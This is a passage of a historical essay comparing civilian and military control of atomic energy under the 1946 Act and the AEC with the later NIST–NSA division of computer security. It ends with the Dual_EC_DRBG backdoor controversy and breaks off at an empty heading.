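The Military Liaison Committee resulted from Vandenberg's amendment. The Secretaries of War and the Navy set its size and chose its members. The commission had to consult the committee on military applications and keep it "fully informed" about them. The committee had to tell the commission about all atomic work in the two departments and could send it written recommendations.

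If the committee objected to something the commission had done, planned to do or failed to do, it could appeal in three steps:

1. The committee had to conclude that the commission's conduct harmed the legal responsibilities of the War or Navy Department.
2. It could then refer the matter to the two secretaries.
3. If either secretary agreed, he could take it to the president, whose decision was final.

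The committee had no veto, and the Act did not require the commission to stop work while an appeal was pending. A general who disliked a decision had to persuade a civilian secretary to take the case to the president. The right to appeal was still fairly strong, because few parts of the government can by law take another agency's decision to the president.

The Act also gave the armed forces a place inside the commission. It created four divisions, for research, production, engineering and military application, and required the director of the last to be a member of the armed forces. This was the only post for which Congress waived the old rule. As in the May–Johnson bill, the officer kept his military commission and received the civilian salary of $14,000. But the Atomic Energy Commission appointed him and decided which of its powers his division would exercise.

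#### Material and weapons

The commission became the owner of all fissionable material in the United States. It would compensate people who held any and could let them keep possession of it. The commission also owned every plant that could produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private companies could operate these plants under contract, as they had during the war. Ordinary uranium and thorium stayed in private hands, but once they had been mined, nobody could transfer or export more than trivial quantities without a license.

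The Act gave researchers better terms than the May–Johnson bill would have. It required no license for research and development on atomic energy. It also directed the commission to distribute enough fissionable material for "widespread independent research", though no applicant could have enough for a weapon. The commission's research contracts could not bar scientists from publishing, except where the law already did.

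The president made the main decisions about weapons. The commission could make bombs only with his express consent, renewed at least once a year, and he also set the amount of fissionable material it produced. The Act transferred all existing atomic weapons and their parts from the Army to the commission, which met the demand for civilian custody. Yet the president could direct the commission to give the military weapons or material for any use he thought national defense required. He could also authorize the military to make its own atomic weapons. He needed neither a vote in Congress nor the commission's agreement to do either.

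Civilian custody was therefore a default that a president could change by himself. The Act made the president the arbiter between the commission and the military, but, as The President and the Bomb points out, it contained no rule on the use of the weapons. It therefore left open who could order an attack.

McMahon's committee also designed the bill to fit any future system of international control. An international agreement approved by Congress, or a treaty approved by the Senate, would override any conflicting provisions of the Act.

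#### Restricted Data

In section 10 of the act, Congress created a new class of secret information, Restricted Data. It covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. The only exception was data that the commission had determined could be published without harming the common defense and security.

Information normally becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists until the commission releases it, which is why people later described it as "born secret". The definition does not depend on who produced the information or who paid for the work. If a physicist with no government job, contract or license worked out a new bomb design on paper, his calculations would be Restricted Data under the Act. The May–Johnson bill would probably not have covered him, because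 its security regulations reached only people with an official or licensed connection to the work.

The penalties depended on what the person intended or had reason to believe.

| Offense involving Restricted Data | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing or acquiring it | Intent to injure the United States | Death or life imprisonment, if the jury recommended it |
| Disclosing or acquiring it | Intent to give a foreign nation an advantage | $20,000 fine, 20 years in prison, or both |
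| Disclosing it | Reason to believe it would be used to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | $10,000 fine, 10 years in prison, or both |

The Act punished spies more harshly than the May–Johnson bill, whose heaviest penalty was 30 years in prison. It was more lenient toward carelessness, because it dropped the War Department's penalty for honest mistakes. A scientist who published a paper could still worry, though, because the Act also punished anyone who disclosed restricted data with reason to believe it would give a foreign nation an advantage. Foreigners read scientific journals and might well gain one.

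Congress gave enforcement to civilians. The FBI investigated violations, and nobody could face prosecution under the section unless the Attorney General expressly ordered it. Before a contractor or license holder let anyone see Restricted Data, the FBI had to report on that person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the commission had to approve the access. The commission also could not hire anyone until the FBI had investigated them, except in an emergency. People from the Manhattan Project could keep working while the FBI cleared the backlog.

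#### Oversight by Congress

The last new institution was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. No party could hold more than five of the nine seats from either house. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities, and each house had to send it every bill that mainly concerned atomic energy. The committee could subpoena documents and witnesses and hire its own experts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, it was the only permanent joint committee in modern times with authority over legislation.

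Most members of Congress could not see the secrets they would need to judge the commission's work. The specialized committee gave eighteen members that access, which was better than none having it. However, the rest of Congress would have to depend on those eighteen, and the public would depend on them even more.

#### The three texts compared

| Point | May–Johnson bill | First McMahon draft | Act of 1946 |
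|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Nine part-time members | Five full-time members | Five full-time members |
| Serving officers as commissioners | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Formal military role | Officers could fill any seat and both top staff jobs | No liaison committee | Liaison committee with an appeal to the president; an officer heads one division |
| Fissionable material | Use required consent; the commission could take private supplies | Government ownership | Government ownership |
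| Finished weapons | Army's atomic property passes to the commission | Commission has custody | Commission has custody unless the president orders delivery |
| Information | Security regulations that the commission would write | Emphasis on dissemination | Restricted Data, secret unless released |
| Reporting to Congress | Annual report, with some property details withheld | No joint committee | Two reports a year and a joint committee |

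### What each side won

McMahon and Truman won on the structure of the commission. It was civilian and full-time, owned the fissionable material and the plants that produced it, and took over the bombs. It had five members instead of the three Truman wanted, but the Act contained nearly everything else he had asked for in his February letter.

The scientists had a more mixed result. They defeated the part-time commission with its powerful administrator, the consent requirement for research and the criminal penalty for honest mistakes. But many of them had objected to the May–Johnson bill mainly because of its secrecy, and the Act's secrecy rules were in some ways worse. They covered information that no government employee had ever seen, required FBI reports on a person's associations for much atomic work, and allowed the death penalty. Having a civilian agency apply these rules instead of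 the Army was little help to a researcher who wanted to discuss his work, which suggests that the slogan of civilian control had drawn attention away from openness.

The armed forces lost their plants, their bombs and any chance of a seat on the commission, but they kept a guaranteed flow of information, the top post in the weapons division and a way to appeal to the president when they disagreed with the commission. This was a good outcome for an institution that had just lost the public argument, and much of it was due to Vandenberg, who had also led the senators in rejecting the House's proposal for a military commissioner. The act did not grant Groves's demand for military custody of the bombs, but a president who agreed with him could grant it without going back to Congress.

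Private industry won the least from the compromise. A company could run a government plant for a fee, but it could not own the material processed there or patent a better way of producing that material. The commission could license a commercial use of atomic energy only after it had reported on that use to the president, he had sent the report to Congress, and 90 days of the session had passed.

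## What civilian control did in practice, 1947 to 1975

The Atomic Energy Commission took over the Army's program on January 1, 1947. Its first chairman was David Lilienthal, a lawyer who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. In April he told Truman that the country had about 13 bombs, all unassembled, and no team competent to put them together. Truman was shocked, according to *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense [Atomic Energy], 1978), a top-secret Pentagon study that the government has since partly declassified.

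The commissioners' position was also weak. Their first terms ended in August 1948, and Truman renominated all five for the full staggered terms set by the 1946 Act. Republican leaders would not let the Senate consider the nominations, and Congress instead extended the old terms by two years. Truman signed the extension because the terms were about to run out, but he complained in a statement (Truman Library, 1948) that it gave the program an air of uncertainty and partisan politics.

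### Who held the bombs

Custody means physical possession of finished weapons or their nuclear parts, not the authority to order their use. The 1946 Act gave custody to the commission but let the president transfer it. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the commission, dates the dispute over custody to the summer of 1947. That November General Lewis Brereton, chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, wrote to Lilienthal that the services had to hold the bombs to be ready to use them at all times. Lilienthal answered that only the president could change the arrangement.

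In May 1948 the commission and the military spent several days in New Mexico trying to settle who should hold the bombs. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, argued that the bombs needed constant inspection by people skilled enough to notice faults and design improvements. He did not think soldiers could learn to do this. General Kenneth Nichols, Groves's wartime deputy, replied for the services that men could not rely in battle on a weapon they had never handled or repaired. He also wanted a single chain of command from the president to the bomber crew. Donald Carpenter, the Liaison Committee's new civilian chairman, proposed that the military hold the bombs and give the commission's scientists access to them. The commissioners rejected his proposal on June 18.

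Six days later the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain and Germany but kept the atomic bombs in the United States. On July 21, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal took the dispute to the White House. The meeting lasted 15 minutes, according to Lilienthal's notes in the National Security Archive's *Meeting with the President* (1948). Kenneth Royall, who had helped write the War Department's bill in 1945 and was now Secretary of the Army, said that 98 percent of atomic spending was going to weapons, which made no sense if the country was not going to use them. Lilienthal thought the presentation could only have increased Truman's doubts about trusting the military. He was hardly a neutral witness, but a second note of the meeting, probably Forrestal's, is consistent with his account. In that note, the National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House* (1948),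 Truman says that responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he proposed to keep it.

Truman announced his refusal on July 24. In the statement (Truman Library, 1948), he cited that spring's weapons tests in the Pacific as evidence that civilians and officers could work together. His formal reply to Forrestal gave more practical reasons, including the close connection between custody and weapons research. Although the decision sounded final in public, he told Forrestal privately that they might reexamine the question after the November election.

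The military had meanwhile taken over most of the daily work. At one storage site, code-named Baker, the commission had 11 employees in 1950 and the armed forces had about 500. The soldiers guarded, inspected and repaired the bombs under the commission's supervision. This weakened Bradbury's argument about competence and meant that civilian custody already depended more on legal authority than on who physically handled the weapons.

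The formal transfers began with the Korean War:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| Summer 1950 | Truman lets the military store the non-nuclear parts of bombs in Britain, on Guam and on an aircraft carrier. The nuclear cores stay with the commission. |
| April 1951 | Truman orders the first transfer of cores, a small number, which reach the Air Force on Guam in June. |
| September 1952 | Truman agrees in principle that the Pentagon should hold all weapons overseas and as many at home as readiness requires. |
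| June 1953 | Eisenhower approves cores to match the parts already stored on ships and at bases where the United States needs no other country's consent. |
| August 1955 | Eisenhower sends hydrogen bombs to military bases but keeps weapons above 600 kilotons in the commission's custody. |
| February 1959 | Eisenhower transfers these larger weapons too, which leaves the military with about 82 percent of the stockpile. |
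| February 1967 | Johnson transfers the rest. |

Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal as chairman, learned of the 1951 request only indirectly. He called the White House and found that Truman had already decided to approve it. At least one of the other commissioners thought their custody was by then "an empty concept". But at about this time the Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected as "untimely" a proposal to give the military enough cores to match all the parts it already held abroad.

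Civilian custody of the largest bombs eventually became largely formal. At first, civilian employees of the commission lived on Air Force bases and sailed with warships to keep control of the nuclear parts. The Pentagon complained that this slowed preparations and that a civilian's presence on an ammunition ship could reveal its cargo to an enemy, however good his cover story. In 1956 and 1957 the commission began appointing military commanders as its custodians, so the same officer could command the unit that would use a bomb and hold that bomb on behalf of the civilian agency.

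Eisenhower loosened control in other ways. In April 1956 he approved a procedure that would automatically transfer all the commission's finished weapons to the military if certain commanders declared a defense emergency. Along with this procedure, he authorized in advance the use of nuclear weapons to defend the United States against air attack. In 1960 the government ended the automatic transfer and required an order from the Joint Chiefs or someone above them.

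By 1966 the commission was due to keep only about 1,800 weapons, roughly 6 percent of the total. Although the dispute over custody had once involved the president and most of his defense officials, the commission's own chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed handing over the remaining weapons because doing so would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year.

### Feaver's explanation

In *Guarding the Guardians*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (1992) explains this history through two demands on any nuclear force. The weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never go off otherwise. Measures that help meet one demand often make the other harder to meet, as the 1946 argument over custody had already shown.

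Under what Feaver calls assertive control, civilians involve themselves in military operations and put physical or procedural barriers between officers and the weapons. Under delegative control, they set general policy and trust officers to carry it out. Civilian custody is a very strong form of assertive control, and the transfers of custody in the 1950s moved the United States a long way toward delegation.

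The theory implies that civilian custody lasts while there is time to hand the weapons over and while civilian leaders fear misuse more than delay. The first condition disappeared in the 1950s, as Soviet bombers, and later missiles, shortened the warning of an attack and American missiles had to be ready within minutes. Weapon design also changed. Civilians could keep the cores of early bombs while the military kept the rest, but later "sealed-pit" weapons had the core built in, which left a custodian no separate core to withhold. Urgency does not explain everything, however, since Truman refused to transfer the bombs even during the Berlin blockade, a serious crisis.

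Civilians later recovered some control by other means. In 1960 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy questioned the Pentagon's plans to load American bombs onto allied aircraft that could take off at short notice. Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman, thought this amounted to joint possession with a foreign country, which Congress had not approved. That autumn the committee authorized an investigation in Europe. Its members recommended better safeguards, and in 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for nuclear weapons in Europe. An officer could keep a locked weapon beside its launcher but could not fire it until someone higher up sent the code. For weapons that had them, the locks made assertive control possible without civilian custody.

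### The hydrogen bomb

The commission's greatest internal dispute followed the first Soviet atomic test, on August 29, 1949. Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and a few other scientists wanted an urgent effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which would use an ordinary atomic explosion to fuse hydrogen nuclei. Such a bomb could be hundreds of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody yet knew how to make it work.

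The commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb. Eight of the nine members met at the end of October 1949, and all of them advised against an all-out program. They doubted that the design would work and feared that the program would use reactor capacity needed for plutonium. They also objected that the weapon's explosive power had no obvious limit, so its main use would be to destroy cities. Six of them thought the United States should never build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to invite other countries to renounce it too. In the same report, the committee recommended making more atomic bombs, including some for the battlefield.

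The five commissioners split over the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed an urgent program to build it, while Lewis Strauss and Gordon Dean favored one. McMahon, who had written civilian control into law in 1946 and now chaired the Joint Committee, pressed Truman hard to build the bomb. He saw no moral difference between one very large explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage. The Joint Chiefs also wanted the weapon. Truman appointed Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him. When they met him on January 31, 1950, he asked whether the Russians could build it, heard that they could, and decided within minutes to go ahead. He announced the decision that day.

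Civilian control gave opponents a formal way to object, and the president received written advice against the weapon from the agency that would have to build it. But the dispute was not simply between cautious civilians and eager soldiers, because many of the people pushing for the bomb were also civilians, including two commissioners, the leading scientists in favor and the chairman of the Joint Committee.

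The public had little part in the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. Senator Edwin Johnson, who had sponsored the May–Johnson bill, revealed the secret work on television in November 1949, apparently by accident. Most of the technical facts were Restricted Data, so the advisers who opposed the bomb could not answer its supporters in public. On November 1, 1952, the commission tested a hydrogen device in the Pacific, in a shot called Mike. It did not declassify the yield of 10.4 megatons until 1964, according to a list of declassification decisions published by the Federation of American Scientists.

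### Secrecy and the Oppenheimer hearing

That list also gives some idea of what the government considered safe to publish. The government cleared medical research as early as 1946, including studies of the effects of the bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but did not release the yields of dozens of 1950s Pacific tests until 1993. In 1994 it released the yields of 20 underground Nevada tests that had leaked radioactivity beyond the test site, most of them conducted under the commission. Some of this secrecy had a clear purpose, since a yield can help a foreign scientist infer how a weapon works. The secrecy also made it harder for people downwind to judge how the tests were affecting them.

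Congress often wanted the commission to be stricter. In 1949 Senator Bourke Hickenlooper accused Lilienthal of "incredible mismanagement", citing missing uranium and a research fellowship the commission had awarded to a communist student. The Joint Committee's majority rejected the general charge, but Congress required loyalty investigations of the commission's research fellows, even those doing unclassified work.

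The most famous case was Oppenheimer's. The Army knew that he had friends and relatives in the Communist Party but cleared him in 1943 because Groves thought him essential. The commission reviewed his file in 1947 and let him keep his clearance. In November 1953 William Borden, until recently the Joint Committee's staff director, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets while they investigated.

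Strauss, by then the commission's chairman, offered Oppenheimer the chance to resign as a consultant. He refused, and Nichols sent him a letter of charges. Nichols had argued for military custody in 1948 and had since retired from the Army to become the commission's general manager. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's associations before and during the war, but one concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, including advice he had given as chairman of a committee created by law.

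A three-member board appointed by the commission heard the case in private in April and May 1954. The commission's lawyer could use classified documents that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see. The FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed reports to Strauss. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed four to one on June 29, a day before his consulting contract would have expired. Their majority opinion relied on "defects" in his character and on his associations, and left out his views on the hydrogen bomb. Smyth, the commission's only scientist, wrote the dissent. In 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the process had been unfair.

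The Army might not have treated Oppenheimer any better in 1954. Groves testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the Act's standard as he understood it. But the commission applied that standard, and it could have found that Oppenheimer met it. Scientists had supported a civilian agency in 1946 partly to escape the Army's security officers. Eight years later that agency humiliated the best-known of them, and other advisers could reasonably conclude that giving unwelcome advice was personally risky.

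### The 1954 Act and the commission's two jobs

Eisenhower signed a new Atomic Energy Act on August 30, 1954, two months after the Oppenheimer decision. Its main purpose was to let private companies build and own nuclear reactors under license from the commission. The act also relaxed the ban on patents and made it easier for companies to see the information they needed. The government kept ownership of the fuel until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964.

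The act also let the Defense Department share some atomic information with allies. In exchange, Congress required the department, like the commission, to keep the Joint Committee fully informed about its atomic work. According to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), Representatives Chet Holifield and Melvin Price warned at the time that the armed forces would keep seeking more control as nuclear weapons became ordinary military equipment. The transfers of the next five years largely confirmed their warning.

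The commission now had the conflicting jobs of promoting and regulating civilian nuclear power. It paid for reactor research, helped companies with their first plants and wanted to show that nuclear electricity was practical, but it also had to decide whether each plant was safe enough to build. The Joint Committee did little to correct the commission's bias toward promotion, because most of its members also wanted reactors built quickly. In 1957, after manufacturers and utilities said they could not proceed without protection, Congress limited the industry's liability for an accident to $560 million, most of which the government would pay.

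A dispute over a reactor near Detroit exposed the conflict early. In 1956 a group of companies applied to build the Fermi plant, a breeder reactor designed to produce more fuel than it used. The commission's expert safety committee said there was not enough information to be sure that the reactor could operate safely at that site. The commission granted a construction permit anyway and at first withheld the committee's report from the public. Labor unions sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961, noting that the owners would need a further safety finding before they could operate the plant. In 1966 part of the reactor's fuel melted. Nobody was hurt, and the accident does not prove that the commission had misjudged the risk. The secrecy about the report is harder to defend, and in 1957 the Joint Committee got Congress to require that such reports be published.

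The commission also judged the health effects of its own bomb tests. On March 1, 1954, a test at Bikini Atoll was more than twice as powerful as its designers expected and spread fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. One of the boat's crew died that September. The commission's reassurances about fallout lost credibility because it wanted the tests to continue. In 1959 Eisenhower set up a separate Federal Radiation Council to advise on exposure limits.

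Reforms inside the commission did not remove the conflict. In 1961 it gave its regulatory staff a separate director who did not report to the general manager, but the same five commissioners remained in charge of both promoting and regulating nuclear power. In 1971 a federal appeals court held that the commission's rules made "a mockery" of the new law on environmental review. At long public hearings in 1972 and 1973, some engineers from the commission's laboratories questioned whether emergency cooling systems would prevent a meltdown. Their doubts had had little influence when raised only within the agency.

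The oil crisis of 1973 gave the government another reason to reorganize, because it wanted one agency for research on all kinds of energy. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974, and the commission ceased to exist in January 1975. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety. The Energy Research and Development Administration handled research and nuclear weapons production until the new Department of Energy replaced it in 1977. Congress abolished the Joint Committee the same year.

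### What military control would have changed

The commission built a very large arsenal. Figures for its early years come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, which also gives the total explosive power through 1994. The warhead totals for 1967 and 1975 come from *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021), published by the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that now builds the weapons.

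| Year | Warheads in the stockpile | Total yield in megatons |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 73 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | 17,546 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | 12,786 |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 7,368 |

The number of warheads peaked in 1967, but total yield peaked in 1960, because the military later replaced many very large bombs with smaller warheads. The commission built more weapons than the stockpile held at any one time, since it kept retiring old weapons and making new ones. FAS's *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013) estimates that the country built about 66,500 weapons in all.

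Some in the military wanted to build even more weapons. At hearings in 1956 and 1957, General James Gavin told the Joint Committee that the Army alone needed 151,000 nuclear weapons, 106,000 of them for the battlefield. An agency run by the Army might have been slower to question such a figure. In 1949 Lilienthal had disputed smaller requests from the Joint Chiefs, which he thought were arbitrary and not based on serious military or political analysis.

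But he lost that argument, and military control probably would not have produced a very different total. The president set the rate of production, as he could have under a military agency, and he usually approved increases after a crisis. *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, a formerly classified study by Wainstein, describes slow growth until the Czech and Berlin crises of 1948, then a much faster buildup after the Soviet test and the outbreak of the Korean War. The armed forces were also not uniformly eager for atomic weapons at the start. A board of Air Force generals concluded in 1945 that the bomb did not require a major change in the postwar air force, and in June 1948 Forrestal still considered atomic weapons powerful but not decisive.

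A different law would most plausibly have mattered for custody of the bombs. The services would probably have held them in 1948, and some might have gone overseas during the Berlin blockade. That would have made the weapons faster to use and easier to use without permission. According to an account published by CrimeReads, Truman still had not clarified when the United States would use atomic bombs, and he may have avoided the subject because he did not want to use them again. While the rules were so unsettled, civilian custody helped establish that the decision belonged to the president. This principle survived the transfer of the weapons to the military, although Eisenhower's advance authorization qualified it.

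A civilian industry might also have developed more slowly under the Army, which had less reason to share materials and information with power companies. The Navy's role in the first large American nuclear power plant makes this less certain. The plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957 and came from a reactor program led by Admiral Hyman Rickover, who worked for the Navy and the commission at the same time. Its design drew on his work on ship reactors.

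A clearer gain from civilian control was the record of dissent. In 1949 the General Advisory Committee and three commissioners told the president in writing why he should not rush to build the hydrogen bomb, and in 1954 Smyth published his reasons for supporting Oppenheimer. Commissioners with fixed terms had more freedom to object than military officers, whose superiors control their careers. The dissenters lost both times, but their arguments gave later historians, and eventually the public, a way to judge the decisions.

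Civilian control did much less about secrecy and safety. The commission enforced loyalty rules harshly because it feared that Congress would accuse it of weakness. It also wanted nuclear power to succeed, which made it a poor judge of the industry's risks. Military control would not have removed either problem. A separate agency that did not have to promote reactors eventually changed reactor regulation, but Congress did not create it until 20 years after the 1954 Act.

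## NIST and the NSA divide computer security, 1984 to 2014

A decade after Congress voted to abolish the Atomic Energy Commission, another dispute over civilian and military control began, over computer security. Since 1965, the civilian National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, had written computer standards for federal agencies under the Brooks Act, while the NSA protected classified information. In 1984 President Reagan extended the NSA's role to many civilian systems that held no classified information. Congress reversed this in 1987, but the NSA kept much of its influence.

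### The 1984 directive

Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145) on September 17, 1984. He had watched *WarGames*, a film about a teenager who breaks into a military computer, and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs whether this could really happen, according to Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016), which draws on a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan. The privacy group EPIC's web page *Computer Security Act of 1987* quotes a memo in which Clinton Brooks, an NSA official, wrote that his agency "engineered" the directive and thereby removed the Bureau from the job. Both accounts could be true, since a worried president would have been receptive to a plan the NSA already wanted.

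The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) covered classified systems and "sensitive, but unclassified" government information whose loss could harm national security. It made the NSA's director the "National Manager" for the security of these systems, with authority to "review and approve all standards". He needed the consent of another agency's head to examine its facilities.

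The Bureau could still issue computer security standards, but only if a steering group approved them. The group included the national security adviser, the director of central intelligence and several Cabinet members, but not the Secretary of Commerce, who oversaw the Bureau. Commerce had a vote on the working committee below the steering group, but defense and intelligence agencies held 12 of the committee's 22 votes. An assistant secretary of defense chaired the committee, and the NSA supplied its permanent staff.

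### The argument in Congress

The NSA had a good case that somebody needed to intervene. In 1985 the General Accounting Office surveyed 25 computer systems at 17 civilian agencies and found every one vulnerable to abuse, fraud or error. Only two had adequate staff training. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) called the directive a positive step, but at the same hearing the auditors warned that agencies might receive conflicting instructions.

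Donald Latham, the assistant secretary of defense who chaired the working committee, and General William Odom, the NSA's director, argued that the NSA already had the experience and that a second program at the Bureau would duplicate its work. Latham also pointed out that Cabinet-level civilians headed the structure. This was civilian control in the oldest sense, but critics wanted a civilian agency to write the standards.

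*Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), the report on the bill by the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, records the critics' objections. Representative Jack Brooks, who had written the Brooks Act, said the NSA had "a propensity and a tendency to classify everything". Representative Dan Glickman, the bill's sponsor, objected to the form of the directive, saying the White House could avoid public notice and congressional oversight by calling a rule a national security directive.

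In October 1986 John Poindexter, the national security adviser, strengthened their case by issuing the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986). Its definition of sensitive information covered other government interests besides national security, including financial, agricultural and technological ones. Raymond Kammer, the Bureau's deputy director, told Congress that it covered any data worth spending money on. The president of Mead Data Central, which ran the Nexis database, feared that the military would restrict what his company could sell. The American Civil Liberties Union and an engineers' association also objected. Poindexter's successor, Frank Carlucci, withdrew the policy in March 1987 after negotiating with the committees considering the bill.

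Banks objected on more practical grounds. They protected electronic payments with the Data Encryption Standard, which the Bureau had issued and the NSA had said it would not recertify after 1988. The NSA wanted to replace it with classified algorithms, according to *Information Security and Privacy* (1994), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. A bank using a classified algorithm would have had to trust the NSA's assurance that it was secure. The government reaffirmed the Data Encryption Standard in 1988.

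### The Computer Security Act of 1987

The NSA had opposed an earlier version of Glickman's bill, according to the 1986 CIA memo *Update on Computer Security Legislation*. That version failed to get the two-thirds vote it needed in the House. While Congress was considering the next version, it received proposals to let the NSA write technical guidelines that the Bureau would have to use. The House Government Operations Committee objected that technical work made up nearly all current research on security standards, so the Bureau would have kept formal responsibility for the standards but done little of the work.

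The White House conceded this point in May 1987. James Miller, its budget director, wrote that the Bureau would treat the NSA's guidelines as advisory and that Commerce could issue different standards where civilian agencies needed them. Reagan signed the *Computer Security Act of 1987* (U.S. Congress, 1988) on January 8, 1988.

The Act made the Bureau responsible for security standards for federal systems that held sensitive but unclassified information. Classified systems and those used for intelligence, military command or weapons stayed with the security agencies. The Secretary of Commerce could make the Bureau's standards binding on federal agencies. The president could overrule the Secretary, but had to do so personally and notify Congress.

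Congress required the Bureau to "coordinate closely" with the NSA and other agencies, but not to agree with the NSA. The Bureau had to use the NSA's technical guidelines only to the extent that it judged them suitable for civilian systems. Agencies had to send their security plans to both the Bureau and the NSA for comment, and at least one NSA employee would sit on a new advisory board at Commerce.

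In 1990 a new presidential directive, NSD-42, limited the NSA director's role as national manager to national security systems, which brought White House policy into line with the Computer Security Act of 1987. NIST (1991) told other agencies that the Act and the directive had clarified the division of work between NIST and the NSA.

### The 1989 memorandum

NIST and the NSA had meanwhile signed an agreement that made the division less clear. The NSA's director, Vice Admiral William Studeman, and Kammer, by then NIST's acting director, signed it in March 1989, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Commerce Department to Protect Sensitive Information* (1989) reported. It set up a working group with three members from each agency, which would review new security techniques before NIST disclosed them to the public. A disagreement would proceed as follows:

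1. The working group had 60 days to settle it.
2. If it failed, either agency could take the matter to the Secretaries of Commerce and Defense.
3. The dispute could then go to the president through the National Security Council.
4. NIST and the NSA could take no action on the matter until someone resolved it.

This process resembles the appeal that Congress gave the Military Liaison Committee in 1946, but the fourth step is very different. The Atomic Energy Commission could continue its work during an appeal, while NIST had to wait. The NSA could therefore delay a project by refusing to agree, a power that Congress had never voted to give it.

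Milton Socolar of the General Accounting Office told a House subcommittee in May 1989 that the agreement seemed to give the NSA more than the consulting role Congress had intended (Socolar 1989, *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*). He said it could also let a president stop a standard before Commerce issued it, without the notice to Congress that the Act required. NIST had also agreed to accept the NSA's security ratings of certain computer systems without doing its own evaluation, and to request the NSA's help on all matters involving cryptographic algorithms.

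NIST answered that the review applied only to proposed research in new areas, and that the NSA had shown it compelling security reasons for reviewing such projects early. Socolar replied that even this would allow long delays to work that was supposed to be NIST's. He conceded that the agreement did not legally bind the Secretary of Commerce and that a determined secretary might still keep control. But NIST had chosen to make the agreement, about a year after Congress gave it the right to refuse.

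In the early 1990s NIST proposed a standard for digital signatures, which show who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. The NSA had developed the algorithm. Supporters of RSA, a rival method, claimed that the NSA was promoting the algorithm because it contained a backdoor, according to Koblitz and Menezes in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*. In answers published by PRIVACY Forum, the NSA said it knew of no weakness and pointed out that the Defense Department was testing the standard for its own messages. This was decent evidence of good faith, but assurance that the algorithm was safe still came mainly from the agency under suspicion.

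### Dual_EC_DRBG

In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers. One, called Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. Encryption programs use random numbers to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can often read the messages.

The method uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that one can add together by a fixed rule. Multiplying a point by a number means adding it to itself that many times. This is easy to do, but for a well-chosen curve, nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the result to the number. The standard supplied two fixed points, P and Q. To produce output, the generator starts with a secret number *s* and does two things:

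1. It multiplies Q by *s*, takes one coordinate of the resulting point, drops 16 bits and releases the rest as random output.
2. It multiplies P by *s* and uses one coordinate of that point as the next secret number.

Suppose whoever chose the points knew a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. An eavesdropper with *d* could take one block of output, try the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits and recover the point *s*Q. Multiplying it by *d* gives *s*P, because *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q). This reveals the generator's next secret number, and from it all later output. The eavesdropper would need only a little more output to check which guess was correct.

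Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described this possibility in August 2007. The standard did not explain where the points came from, but Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse the NSA of knowing *d*. The security writer Bruce Schneier, quoted by the software developer Willison, wrote that the method made no sense as a trapdoor because it was "public, and rather obvious", and that it was too slow for anyone to use willingly. But RSA Security, a large supplier of encryption software, had made the method the default in one of its products.

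NIST left the method in its standard for six more years. In September 2013, newspapers published documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden that described an NSA program to weaken commercial encryption and influence standards. The New York Times linked the program to Dual_EC_DRBG. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the method and reopened the standard for public comment. In April 2014, it removed the method from its draft revision.

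Nobody has published *d*, so there is no mathematical proof that the NSA had it, but the circumstantial evidence is strong. Michael Wertheimer, a former NSA research director, wrote in 2015 that the agency should have dropped its support as soon as researchers found the possible trapdoor.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

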